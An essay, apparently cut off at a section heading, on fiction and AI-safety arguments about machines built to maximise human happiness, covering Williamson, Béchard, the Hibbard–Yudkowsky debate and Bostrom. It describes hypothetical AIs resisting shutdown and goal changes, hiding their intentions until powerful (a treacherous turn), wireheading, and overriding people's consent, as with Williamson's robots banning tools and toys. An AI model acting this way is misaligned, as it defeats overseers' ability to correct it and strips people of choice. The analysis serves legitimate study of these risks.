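# Fiction about an AI whose only goal is human happiness, and how that goal goes wrong

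## The premise, and what "happiness" can mean in it

Since the 1940s, science fiction writers have often written about a powerful machine whose only aim is to make people happy, or to keep them safe, and which succeeds. These machines are not malicious, and they work as designed, but the results are mostly frightening. Writers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about why.

A recent example is *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*, a January 2025 novel by the Canadian-American writer Deni Ellis Béchard. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, an essay on the book's origins, Béchard traces it to 2019, when he was preparing a magazine feature on AI and the news media and wondered what kind of world a superintelligent AI might create for us if it held to our values. The essay's headline puts the question in terms of happiness. He had been reading *Superintelligence*,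 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and had stopped at its best-known thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser, an AI that is given only the task of making paperclips and ends up turning the universe into them. Béchard accepted the warning but thought a machine was far more likely to cause disaster by following a good human value too strictly.

Béchard's reasoning starts from the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. A warehouse robot can probably keep that law, but an AI that drives the cars and runs the world's shipping cannot, because somebody will get hurt whatever it does, and it must eventually choose whom to sacrifice. Béchard sees only one way to avoid that choice, which is to abolish every situation in which a person can come to harm. Since people are the greatest danger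 to one another, the machine would have to separate them forever. The second half of the idea came during the COVID-19 lockdown, when he bought a virtual reality headset to relieve his restlessness. A machine that had separated everybody could give each person a private world that fits their desires, as it does in the novel.

Such a machine holds rigidly to one of our values and sacrifices the rest, so it is a bit odd to describe it as holding to our values. Béchard seems to recognize this, since he calls the separation a misalignment in *Deni Ellis Béchard*, an interview with Zafar-Arif. Misalignment is the usual word in AI research for a gap between what a system pursues and what people want from it.

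### A machine with one goal

The paperclip maximiser predates the book in which Béchard found it. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to illustrate what might happen if programmers made a mistake in a superintelligence's goals. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing, and large corporations, which have many skills but are too loosely joined to count as one mind.

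A machine's terminal goal, which Bostrom called its "top goal", is the thing it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. People have terminal goals too, though less clearly defined ones. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something worth having only for what it brings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. His claim is about which minds are possible, and he added that it does not tell us how easy any of them would be to build.

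A machine of this sort also has a reason to keep its original goal. If its makers want to replace human happiness with another goal and it lets them, there will be less happiness as it understands the term, so by its own standard it should stop them. It has the same reason to stop anyone from switching it off. This is why people in the stories have to live permanently with a badly worded instruction.

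Writers on AI often describe a single-minded agent by means of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent then tries to make as high as possible. Where the agent cannot be sure what its actions will lead to, it weighs each number by its probability and picks the action *a* for which the sum

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

is greatest, where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P* is the probability of each outcome given the action, and *U* is the utility function. The danger lies in what the function leaves out. If *U* counts only minutes of pleasant feeling, then a world with a million such minutes and no friendships scores higher than a world with 999,999 of them and a great many friendships. The machine has nothing against friendship. Friendship simply adds nothing to the number, so the machine will trade all of it away for one more minute.

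No one can count minutes of pleasant feeling directly either, so the builders would have to pick a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as smiles. Economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, pleasure and pain were too hard to measure and to compare between people, so economists took well-being to be the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. This led to utility functions for individuals.

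A happiness goal is less obviously wrong than a paperclip goal, because people do want happiness, and a world full of it might look like a success even to the people who ordered it. Bostrom drew this contrast too when, in the sentence right after his paperclip example, he warned of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. So Béchard's scenario is closer to Bostrom's worry than his essay suggests. To get around careless wording, Bostrom proposed asking the superintelligence to work out what its makers really meant, an instruction that machines in fiction seldom get.

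### What the machine would have to aim at

"Make people happy" is an ambiguous order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates two meanings of the noun: a state of mind, and a life that goes well for the person living it. In experiments that the Happier Lives Institute summarises, about two thirds of people used the word for an emotional state, and the rest used it for whatever is ultimately good for a person.

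Even the first meaning leaves the machine with a choice of three goals. It could aim for more pleasant than unpleasant experience, for a sound emotional condition, or for satisfaction with life as a whole. The first two can differ. For example, a deeply distressed man may keep himself busy enough to have a mostly pleasant time, but break down whenever the house goes quiet. Satisfaction with life depends partly on people's standards for a good enough life, and a superintelligence might well find it easier to lower those standards than to improve people's lives.

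The second meaning, a life that goes well, is what philosophers call well-being. Most of them still divide theories of well-being into the three kinds described in Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonism is the view that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. On the desire-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On the objective-list view, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not people enjoy or want them.

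Suppose a woman of seventy lost her husband in the spring. The machine can offer her a pill that ends her grief, a simulation she could not tell from her husband, or regular visits from a neighbour who knew him and will talk honestly about his death.

A hedonist machine compares amounts of pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. By that measure the pill probably wins, unless mornings with the false husband are more pleasant still. The deception doesn't reduce her pleasure as long as she never discovers it. The neighbour comes last, since some of those conversations will hurt. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure when they do not aim at it directly, so friendship may bring more pleasure over a lifetime than any drug. This is reasonable for human beings with ordinary means, but less reassuring for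 a superintelligence, because Bostrom's list of what such a machine could probably develop includes fine control of human mood, which would let it produce pleasure directly.

Philosophers use an oyster to illustrate another consequence of Bentham's measure. If only the length and intensity of pleasure count, an oyster's life of faint pleasure would be better than eighty full human years, provided it lasted long enough. Some people accept this, but those who don't have reason to worry about a machine that offers the widow ten thousand years of mild contentment.

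The desire-satisfaction machine has to find out what she wants. She first wants her husband back, which the machine cannot give her. A simulation of him is a poor substitute if she also wants not to be deceived. Parfit points out that if she wants the truth about her own life and does not have it, her life goes worse even if she never finds out. If she knows that the husband is a simulation and wants him anyway, the machine should provide him. If she would rather grieve with a clear head, it should not give her the pill. Parfit mentions Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria.

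The desire theory sounds more respectful than hedonism, but a machine could abuse it. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. It gives you no pleasure, but you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and the supply never runs out. If well-being is the sum of your satisfied desires, the injection makes you better off. Similarly, a machine that cannot satisfy the widow's desire for her husband could raise her total by giving her a daily craving that it can satisfy. Parfit proposes counting only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some large part of it. This seems to deal with the drug, since nearly everyone would prefer a life without the addiction. It is less helpful in the case of someone who, knowing all the facts, most wants to spend her life counting blades of grass, an example Parfit takes from John Rawls. Some philosophers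 think this life would be best for her; others think the case shows that the whole approach is mistaken.

A machine with an objective list would send the neighbour. Parfit's examples of what might be on such a list include knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty. The machine would therefore refuse her the simulated husband, however much she begged for him. The trouble is that it may give her what is good for her against her will. This is paternalism, overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to this objection. The first is that autonomy can itself be on the list. The second is that a theory of what is good for people does not license anyone to impose it on them, so one can hold a demanding view of the good life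 and also a strict rule against interfering. The second reply works for human beings because they have moral rules besides their theory of well-being, but a machine whose terminal goal is well-being has no such rule unless its builders put one in.

Parfit did not choose among the three. He ended by suggesting that each side had seen half of the truth, and that what is good for someone is to have the things on the list while strongly wanting them. For the widow, that would be honest company that she is glad to have. This may well be the best answer, but it is also much the hardest to write down as an instruction.

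### Which stories count

A few writers make happiness itself the machine's goal. More give it a related goal, such as guarding people from harm, preventing injury or satisfying human values. The two kinds belong together because the related goals tend to turn into the goal of happiness. Distress is a form of harm, so a machine that protects people by confining them must also treat the distress this causes, and in the end it must make them content with their confinement.

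The shift from protecting people to making them happy appears at the start of the tradition. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, have orders to serve, obey and guard men from harm, yet within a few pages one of them boasts of its success in "eliminating human unhappiness" on other planets. Descriptions of Béchard's novel also vary between the two goals. Its publisher, Milkweed Editions, says the machine's original task is "to never harm humans and to protect them", while Publishers Weekly says its mandate is to ensure human happiness. Zhou's April 2026 review describes both a directive to protect and a system designed for happiness, and says the machine comes to understand happiness as the constant fulfilment of desire.

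Stories about hostile machines do not fit this premise. If a robot hates people, its hatred causes the misery that follows, and the reader learns nothing about whether happiness was a good thing to ask for. Stories about machines that malfunction do not fit for a similar reason. Aberystwyth University's survey of such fears in fiction includes the robots of the film *Westworld* (1973), which run out of control for no apparent reason, a problem that better engineering would solve. Williamson's robots work perfectly. Stoddard reads his story as part of a conversation among science fiction writers, at a time when readers already knew the benevolent robot well, and Williamson's contribution was to keep the robots benevolent and explore where that led.

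The main works, by date:

- 1947: Williamson's "With Folded Hands", on robots that guard people from harm.
- 1949: his novel *The Humanoids*, about the same robots, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces to a magazine serial of 1948.
- 1953: Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird", on flying machines that prevent murder.
- 1961: James Gunn's *The Joy Makers*, on a society that makes happiness a duty.
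- 2002: Roger Williams's online novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, on an all but omnipotent computer under Asimov's laws.
- 2009: "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about a happiness machine that comes close to getting it right.
- 2012: *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella by a writer who signs as Iceman, on an AI that satisfies human values.
- 2017: "Smile", an episode of *Doctor Who* about robots that keep colonists happy.
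- 2025: Béchard's novel, still drawing reviews in 2026.

Readers of these works disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong in them. Some think the machine pursues a false version of happiness, a stand-in that its makers could measure, and loses the real thing. Others think it could get happiness exactly right and still wrong people, because they never agreed to its care and cannot refuse it. Others object that even if people were happy and had consented, a life of satisfied desires would leave out what matters, such as truth and the company of real people. When Béchard described his scenario to a friend, the friend asked, "Where do I sign up?", and a fair number of philosophers and readers agree with the friend that such a world would be good. Still others reject the premise, arguing that real AI systems do not have one fixed goal.

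## First view: the machine would pursue a false version of happiness

On this view, the machine goes wrong because its builders had it pursue a proxy for happiness. The argument developed in a quarrel between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They argued on mailing lists and in print between 2003 and 2008, often irritably, and neither persuaded the other.

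### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) looked for something better than Asimov's laws. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He preferred to give machines a motive that would lead them to behave well without laws. He chose love, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and to prosper.

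Engineers would begin with fairly simple systems that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use these systems as the source of reward for a far more capable machine, so that it would repeat whatever made people happy and avoid whatever made them unhappy. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and does more of what earns it a reward. The machine could also learn to forecast happiness, as investors' programs forecast share prices, and take its reward from the forecasts.

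Hibbard recognised that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he asked for something closer to a mother's love for her children, which focuses on those who need it most. He also worried about machines that would seek our company when we would rather be alone. But in 2001 he did not discuss a machine that produces the expressions of happiness without the happiness.

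Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one enforceable rule that would help, and by May 2003 Hibbard had responded with a draft law based on his plan. It would require every learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, to have "human happiness" as its only initial source of reward. A program trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise that happiness.

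### A drug, then mannequins

Yudkowsky replied the same day that a machine could satisfy this rule with "euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes people euphoric, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. Earlier that month, Yudkowsky (2003) had told Hibbard that he feared villains less than people who destroy the world by accident, by getting a definition wrong and building a machine that does not do what they expected.

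The next morning Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, a tight loop between stimulus and response, which "has nothing to do with intelligence". An intelligent machine, he argued, builds a model of the world and uses it to work out the long-term effects of its actions. It would associate human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He used himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice is a simple reward for him, but his understanding of the world doesn't lead him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

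On Mother's Day 2003, Hibbard wrote that a baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and that as its mind develops, these simple values become attached to a detailed understanding of who she is. He expected the simple values of any truly intelligent AI to develop in the same way.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with a baby, which I think is too weak to support it, because a baby is born with a brain that evolution has shaped to turn warmth and milk into attachment. A machine could learn everything Hibbard listed about families and friendship and use the knowledge only to predict when its recogniser will fire. If a drug made the recogniser fire more often than friendship did, the machine's excellent model of the world would predict that.

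Hibbard also raised an objection that Yudkowsky never fully answered. He said the mannequin argument works against any definition of a value that rests on something a machine can observe. If he is right, the argument is less about happiness or Hibbard's plan than about every plan of this type, and Yudkowsky would probably have agreed.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

The quarrel resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on the risks of AI. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether the result would be a galaxy covered in tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that molecular smileys would not fool it. In his public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of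 inconsistently assuming that the machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Many people react the same way when they first hear the argument. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore, himself a critic of Yudkowsky's position, called this reaction the majority lay opinion.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine could of course tell the pictures apart, since a trivial program can detect a difference of a single dot. The important question, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote, is whether the machine will classify them as we would, and the pictures do not contain that information. He illustrated this with a story about the US Army, told most fully in *Magical Categories*. He admitted that he had never traced the story to a source, and it may not be true.

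In the story, researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then sorted the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon tested the network on photographs of its own and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

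A larger network would have made the same error, because nothing in the photographs favoured tanks over clouds. If the researchers had wanted a cloud detector, they could have used exactly the same photographs with the same labels, and been dismayed when it detected tanks. Yudkowsky gave a sense of the scale of the problem by counting. A black-and-white image 256 dots wide and 256 high has 65,536 dots, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images, and the number of ways to divide those images into "smile" and "not a smile" is

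$$2^{2^{65{,}536}}.$$

A set of training examples rules out some of these divisions but leaves an enormous number possible. Which one the machine adopts depends on how it learns. Suppose its examples are three smiles, labelled "yes", and a collection of frowns, cats and boats, labelled "no". If it later encounters a molecular smiley face, a rule that counts the smiley as a smile and a rule that excludes it both fit all the training examples.

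Yudkowsky thought that people find the right answer obvious because they consult their own wishes without noticing. Hibbard knows that a molecular smiley is not a smile because he knows he does not want a galaxy full of them. If he were sorting paintings, he might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although it is only paint. New technology also produces cases that the old examples could not have settled. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. No collection of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, since nobody then was on life support.

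Yudkowsky replied to the charge that such a machine would be stupid by saying that we tend to judge stupidity by how far something's goals are from our own. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code", so it contains no second mind that could read the code, notice the mistake and hand it back, as programmers imagine. While the machine is too weak to fill the galaxy with molecular smileys, nobody corrects it for counting them as happiness. Once it is strong enough, correction comes too late, because the smileys vastly outnumber the few human frowns.

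Hibbard no longer wanted to fix the recogniser in advance, and pointed to a two-layer design he had published in 2004. In it, the machine is rewarded for recognising happiness when people agree with its judgements, and the happiness it recognises then serves as the reward for everything else it does. Hibbard argued that people agree closely about what counts as a human being, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to make the same distinction. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build the 2001 version, though he remained unsure that it would fail.

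This is an improvement because the machine's idea of happiness can now change as ours does. But because a machine can observe agreement, it can also manufacture it. Yudkowsky replied by describing a galaxy of tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" In the published chapter, he added a note recording the objection and the newer design but did not withdraw the example.

*Magical Categories* also supposes, for the sake of argument, that Hibbard succeeds completely and gives a machine a concept of "smile" that covers exactly the expressions he would call smiles. The machine would behave well while pleasing people was the only way it could get smiles. Later it would fix people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This argument is separate from the one about tanks, because here the machine has exactly the concept its makers wanted. It still fails because smiles were never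 what they cared about.

### A smile-scorer

An invented example shows how the two men could have described the same machine differently. Suppose a company builds a household assistant that scores each act by how much it will make the owner smile and always chooses the highest-scoring one. The right-hand column gives the real benefit to the owner, which doesn't affect the assistant's choices.

| Act | Smile score | Real benefit |
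|---|---|---|
| Curing an illness | 7 | 9 |
| Telling a joke | 6 | 3 |
| Stimulating the facial muscles | 10 | −10 |

At first the assistant can only cure or joke, and it correctly chooses to cure. Its scores are inaccurate, with the joke scoring twice what it should, but the assistant acts only on their order, which is correct. A tester who watched it for ten years would find no bad decision to report.

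Then the company gives the assistant finer control of electrical currents, or the assistant acquires it on its own. The third act becomes possible and scores 10, so the assistant does it. The benefit to the owner drops from 9 to −10, though the goal hasn't changed and nothing has malfunctioned. This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

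The assistant chooses by the middle column because the company built it that way. Hibbard would say that a really intelligent assistant would know the right-hand column, but even if it could fill in those numbers more accurately than its owner, it would still choose by the middle column. It might use the right-hand column for other purposes, such as predicting that the owner will try to switch it off. The natural remedy is to make it choose by the right-hand column, but if the company had known how to specify that column, it would not have used smiles.

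### Bostrom's repairs

Perhaps the builders could forbid the third act. Bostrom considered such remedies in *Superintelligence*. He calls the failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that the machine meets the goal as stated, but in a way its builders would reject. The legal philosopher John Danaher summarized Bostrom's examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

Bostrom begins with the goal "make us smile". The programmers have jokes in mind, but a superintelligence might find it more efficient to paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a beaming smile. The programmers amend the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The machine complies by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles, which leaves people no better off than before.

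A better fix is to replace smiles with what they were supposed to indicate, as in "make us happy". Bostrom's machine responds by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaving them on. This is the most interesting of the three failures because it is not clear that the machine has misinterpreted the goal. If well-being consists of pleasure, as hedonists hold, the machine may have succeeded. People appalled by the electrodes must mean more by happiness than pleasant feeling, and they have to say what else they mean.

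Each amendment rules out one method, and the machine then looks for the next best. The programmers have to think of every bad method beforehand, because the machine needs to find only one that they missed. People are bad at this because habit stops us from even considering most of the possibilities.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that a proper definition of happiness would be hard to program because programming languages have no built-in term for it. A philosopher can define happiness as the enjoyment of our natural potential, but someone then has to define enjoyment and potential, and so on until everything is expressed in arithmetic and addresses in the computer's memory. This is a strong argument about programs that people write by hand, but it applies less well to systems that learn their concepts from examples, which have other difficulties.

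A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, made a sharper objection. In the reader's example, someone tells the machine to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader asked why we should suppose that the machine understands the first half of that order if it cannot understand the second. I find this fairly persuasive against the idea of a machine that takes words literally. It does not apply to the smile-scorer, which is not interpreting an order.

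Bostrom answered the charge of literalness by writing that "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its goal is to make us happy, not to do what we meant, so it would use its understanding of our intentions only to serve that goal. For instance, it could pretend to follow them until nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky holds the same position, though Bostrom states it more calmly.

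The reading group's comments also help distinguish this kind of machine from the genies of folklore. Genies who grant wishes in horrible ways usually do so to punish the person who wished. Bostrom's machine has no such aim. It does what it was built to do and, in the process, damages things its makers left unstated.

### Pleasing the sponsor

The smile-scorer changed its behaviour when it gained a new ability. Bostrom told the same story about a machine that gains intelligence, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. The AI's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. As it improves, he becomes more satisfied. Eventually it is clever enough to see that electrodes in his brain would delight him more, and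 more reliably, than anything it has done so far.

If the AI is already too powerful to resist, it implants them. If not, it may hide the idea and remain charming until it is. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which a machine suddenly stops cooperating once it is strong enough not to need to. The sponsor's case is unusual because the AI need not be treacherous for most of the story. It may have had no secret plan in its early years, and an inspector who could read all its thoughts would have found only a wish to make the sponsor happy.

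The case undermines a reasonable way of judging safety, which is to infer from experience with cars and industrial robots that smarter machines have fewer accidents. Bostrom thinks this pattern could hold for decades and then reverse.

Danaher was rightly uneasy about the argument. He wrote that its assumptions come with "significant epistemic costs" and that he did not know what to make of all the possibilities Bostrom allows himself. If good behaviour might always be a prelude to a treacherous turn, no amount of it can count in a machine's favour, and it is hard to say what evidence would. He also noted Loosemore's complaint that the argument assumes a certain style of AI, which nobody has to build. Still, the sponsor's case gives a specific reason for distrust without requiring us to distrust all good behaviour: the tests took place before the dangerous option existed.

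### Wireheading

The electrodes are an example of what writers on AI call wireheading, which is producing pleasure or reward by direct stimulation, without the events that normally cause it. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current into their own brains.

In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, asked Hibbard whether he had read the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, and said that the proposed AI would simply find people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard answered that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. He argued that it would learn to recognise a satisfied life as people do, in those who are active and loved and have meaningful work, and not in someone whose pleasure centres are permanently stimulated.

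Powell was not persuaded. If there are pleasure centres, he said, the machine can find the "satisfaction centres" and turn those on. He would not do this to anyone himself because he cares about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI would act only on what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say and how they live are part of how they express their emotions, so a machine that reads those expressions will take their wishes into account. His recogniser now had to read whole lives as well as faces. That makes it much harder to fool but also much harder to build, and it raises most of the questions philosophers dispute about well-being.

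A machine can also wirehead itself. Danaher gives Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to maximise its own future reward signal. It could seize control of the signal and hold it at maximum, and would then have no reason to pursue human happiness. Bostrom expects the machine to behave like an addict and take whatever resources it can to protect its supply of reward.

In 2012 Hibbard published a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, and his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends a different kind of goal. The machine calculates its utility from its model of the world rather than from a reward that arrives through its sensors. Such a machine gains nothing by deceiving its own senses, because it uses that model to choose its actions, and bad information would only lead it to choose badly.

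The book acknowledges that this leaves a problem unsolved. Errors in the model become errors in the goal, so the goal must be updated as the machine learns more, and it is safe only if the machine allows this. But the machine may calculate that an update would make it worse at achieving its present, imperfect goal, and that it should therefore remove the updates.

### Two stories

"Smile", a 2017 *Doctor Who* episode by Frank Cottrell-Boyce, takes place on a distant planet where swarms of microscopic robots called the Vardy have built a city for human colonists. Larger robots with emoji for faces act as go-betweens for the Vardy and the colonists. Everyone wears a badge on their back that shows their mood as an emoji, visible to others but not to the wearer. The robots' job is to keep people happy, and they do it well until someone dies.

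Then an old woman in the advance party dies of natural causes, and those who loved her grieve. The Vardy, which have not encountered grief before, identify it as the enemy of happiness. They remove it by killing the mourners and use their remains to fertilise the garden. Each death causes more grief, so the killing continues until the whole advance party is dead. When the Doctor and his companion Bill arrive, they have to keep smiling to stay alive.

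The robots do what Hibbard feared in 2001 that a machine maximising an average would do. The episode fits Yudkowsky's argument less well. The Vardy do not forge smiles, although a swarm that can build a city could surely have tampered with the badges. They also kill partly out of ignorance, because nothing in their experience had prepared them for mourning. Hibbard could fairly argue that this was a failure of intelligence, and that a more intelligent robot would have understood that grief passes and that people value it. In that respect the Vardy resemble the tank detector, which did perfectly on the examples it had.

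The Doctor compares the robots to a magic haddock that offers a fisherman three wishes. The man asks for his son to come home from the war and for a hundred gold pieces. The son comes home in a coffin, and the king sends the gold in recognition of his heroic death. The story is a short example of perverse instantiation. To solve the problem, the Doctor wipes the robots' memories and then negotiates between them and the colonists who have been asleep aboard their ship, but nobody in the episode produces a better definition of happiness.

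Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers written with Nate Soares. They imagine a chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users and keep them paying. The example resembles Bostrom's, with paying users in place of the sponsor. In the simplest version, the training works and Mink comes to want delighted users. When it becomes superintelligent, it keeps people drugged and confined instead of giving them good lives, because getting expressions of delight this way takes fewer resources.

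Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the optimistic version, since they do not expect training to produce the intended goal at all. Evolution shaped people to like sweet things because sugar carried energy, but people later invented sucralose, which is sweet and has almost none. In the same way, Mink might end up with a taste that artificial conversation partners satisfy better than human beings do, and then it would have no use for people, even drugged ones. Its goal would be one its builders never chose, whereas in Hibbard's plan and Bostrom's examples the machine pursues the goal its builders chose, which is the wrong one.

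The parable is easy to believe as a story about business, since companies do train chatbots partly on whether users like the answers, and a separate literature covers the flattery that can result. The step from flattery to drugs and confinement depends on the same assumption as the sponsor's case, that a far more powerful Mink would still try to maximize the same thing.

### Models that know what happiness means

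The obvious objection is that machines now understand the word "happiness". If asked whether a paralysed grin is a form of happiness, or whether a sponsor who wants to be happy would welcome electrodes, any leading chatbot will say no, give sensible reasons and probably mention Bostrom.

I think this counts against Yudkowsky more than his defenders tend to allow. In *Magical Categories* he wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of a word like "good", which no set of training examples could fully mark out. Language models have learned many such boundaries from ordinary text, well enough to handle odd cases that nobody labelled for them. He also mocked the idea that a neural network trained on winning and losing games could play good chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained a neural network on games against itself and learned to play superb chess,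 though it also searched through possible moves.

The usual defence is that the dispute was always about motives, and that nobody doubted a superintelligence would know what we meant. Both men's writings offer good evidence for this. Yudkowsky agreed in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell smileys from smiles, and Bostrom said in 2014 that it may well understand us perfectly. On this reading, a chatbot's good answer about electrodes shows that it knows the right-hand column of the table, but not which column guides its actions.

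But the defence is not quite complete. In Hibbard's design the recogniser supplies the motive, so a machine that learns a better concept of happiness early enough can have a better goal. If engineers can now train a system that judges happiness about as well as a thoughtful person does, they could use its judgments as the reward. This would be far better than a reward based on smiles, because the electrodes would score very low.

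It is harder to know whether those judgments would hold up. A model that answers a question about electrodes is judging a case that a person thought of. A superintelligence rewarded by the model would search through cases nobody has thought of for the one the model rates highest, and that search would tend to find any mistakes in the model's judgment. The learned concept therefore has to be accurate about the strangest cases as well as the familiar ones. Yudkowsky may be right about this even if he was wrong about how much of a concept examples can convey.

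The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection to the 2025 book's analogy with evolution. He argued that AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce systems that stick to their aim in unfamiliar surroundings, and that they can observe how a model behaves on rare and peculiar inputs. This seems right, and it makes the sucralose comparison too weak for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It answers the sponsor's case less well, because a peculiar input in a test differs from a real opportunity that the model has never had before.

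At least one developer has written the intended distinction down. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, someone we return to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled to. Hibbard could cite this as the kind of instruction he was told no machine could absorb. Yudkowsky could point out that Anthropic admits in the same document that its training methods are imperfect, so a model may not turn out as the document describes.

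## Second view: care without consent takes away freedom

The second view objects that people never agreed to the machine's care and cannot refuse it. A better definition of happiness would not answer this objection. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is the classic example. Its machines take away people's freedom gradually, and most of the steps look reasonable.

### "With Folded Hands"

Underhill sells androids, large and clumsy household robots, in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds that a competitor has opened down the road. Its staff are humanoids, small black robots from the planet Wing IV, all controlled by a single mechanical brain. They follow a Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

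The humanoids first try to sell their service. In the Astounding Science Fiction version, one offers Underhill a free trial and hands him a booklet of before-and-after pictures. The next morning another brings him a form that would sign his property over to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service, and invites him to consult his attorney. Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. The humanoid replies that this is "impossible, under the Prime Directive", because nobody needs to take care of himself any more.

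The humanoids ask for consent, but a refusal makes very little difference. Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts the free trial while he is at work, and the robot in his kitchen then tells him that it can leave only if she asks. He never signs the form. His bank stops lending to him, and soon humanoids are working at the bank and filing for his bankruptcy. The judges and attorneys already have humanoid assistants, so the case moves quickly, and within days robots arrive with eviction orders and knock the agency down, all legally. Work ends more pleasantly for other people. One of Underhill's own salesmen calls to say that he has a humanoid now and it tells him he doesn't have to work.

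The humanoids then begin to ban things. One that is helping the police stops Underhill for running a light and tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. In the later part of the story, which Sam Moskowitz reprinted in his anthology *Doorway Into Time*, the robots rebuild the family's house with doors that only a humanoid can open and taps that only a humanoid can work, in case someone tries to drown himself. They remove the tools, the archery set, the son's football, Aurora's sewing needles and her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. When Underhill bitterly suggests that they might leave the children some wooden blocks, a humanoid replies that wood is hard and can splinter, and offers plastic ones. In the end they take away Aurora's sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life.

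The Directive gives the humanoids no reason to weigh a danger against the benefits of accepting it. A football might hurt a boy, and his enjoyment of football does not make him safer, so the humanoids have to take the ball away.

Underhill's eleven-year-old daughter, Gay, who wants to be a great musician, gives up the violin although nobody has forbidden it. The humanoids who teach her play so well that she sees no point in going on. A strict rule about consent would have prevented the ban on football, but Gay would still have given up the violin. Williamson doesn't separate the complaint that people are forbidden to do things from the complaint that they lose their reason to do them, and readers who find the story unbearable may be reacting more to the second.

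### From guarding people to operating on them

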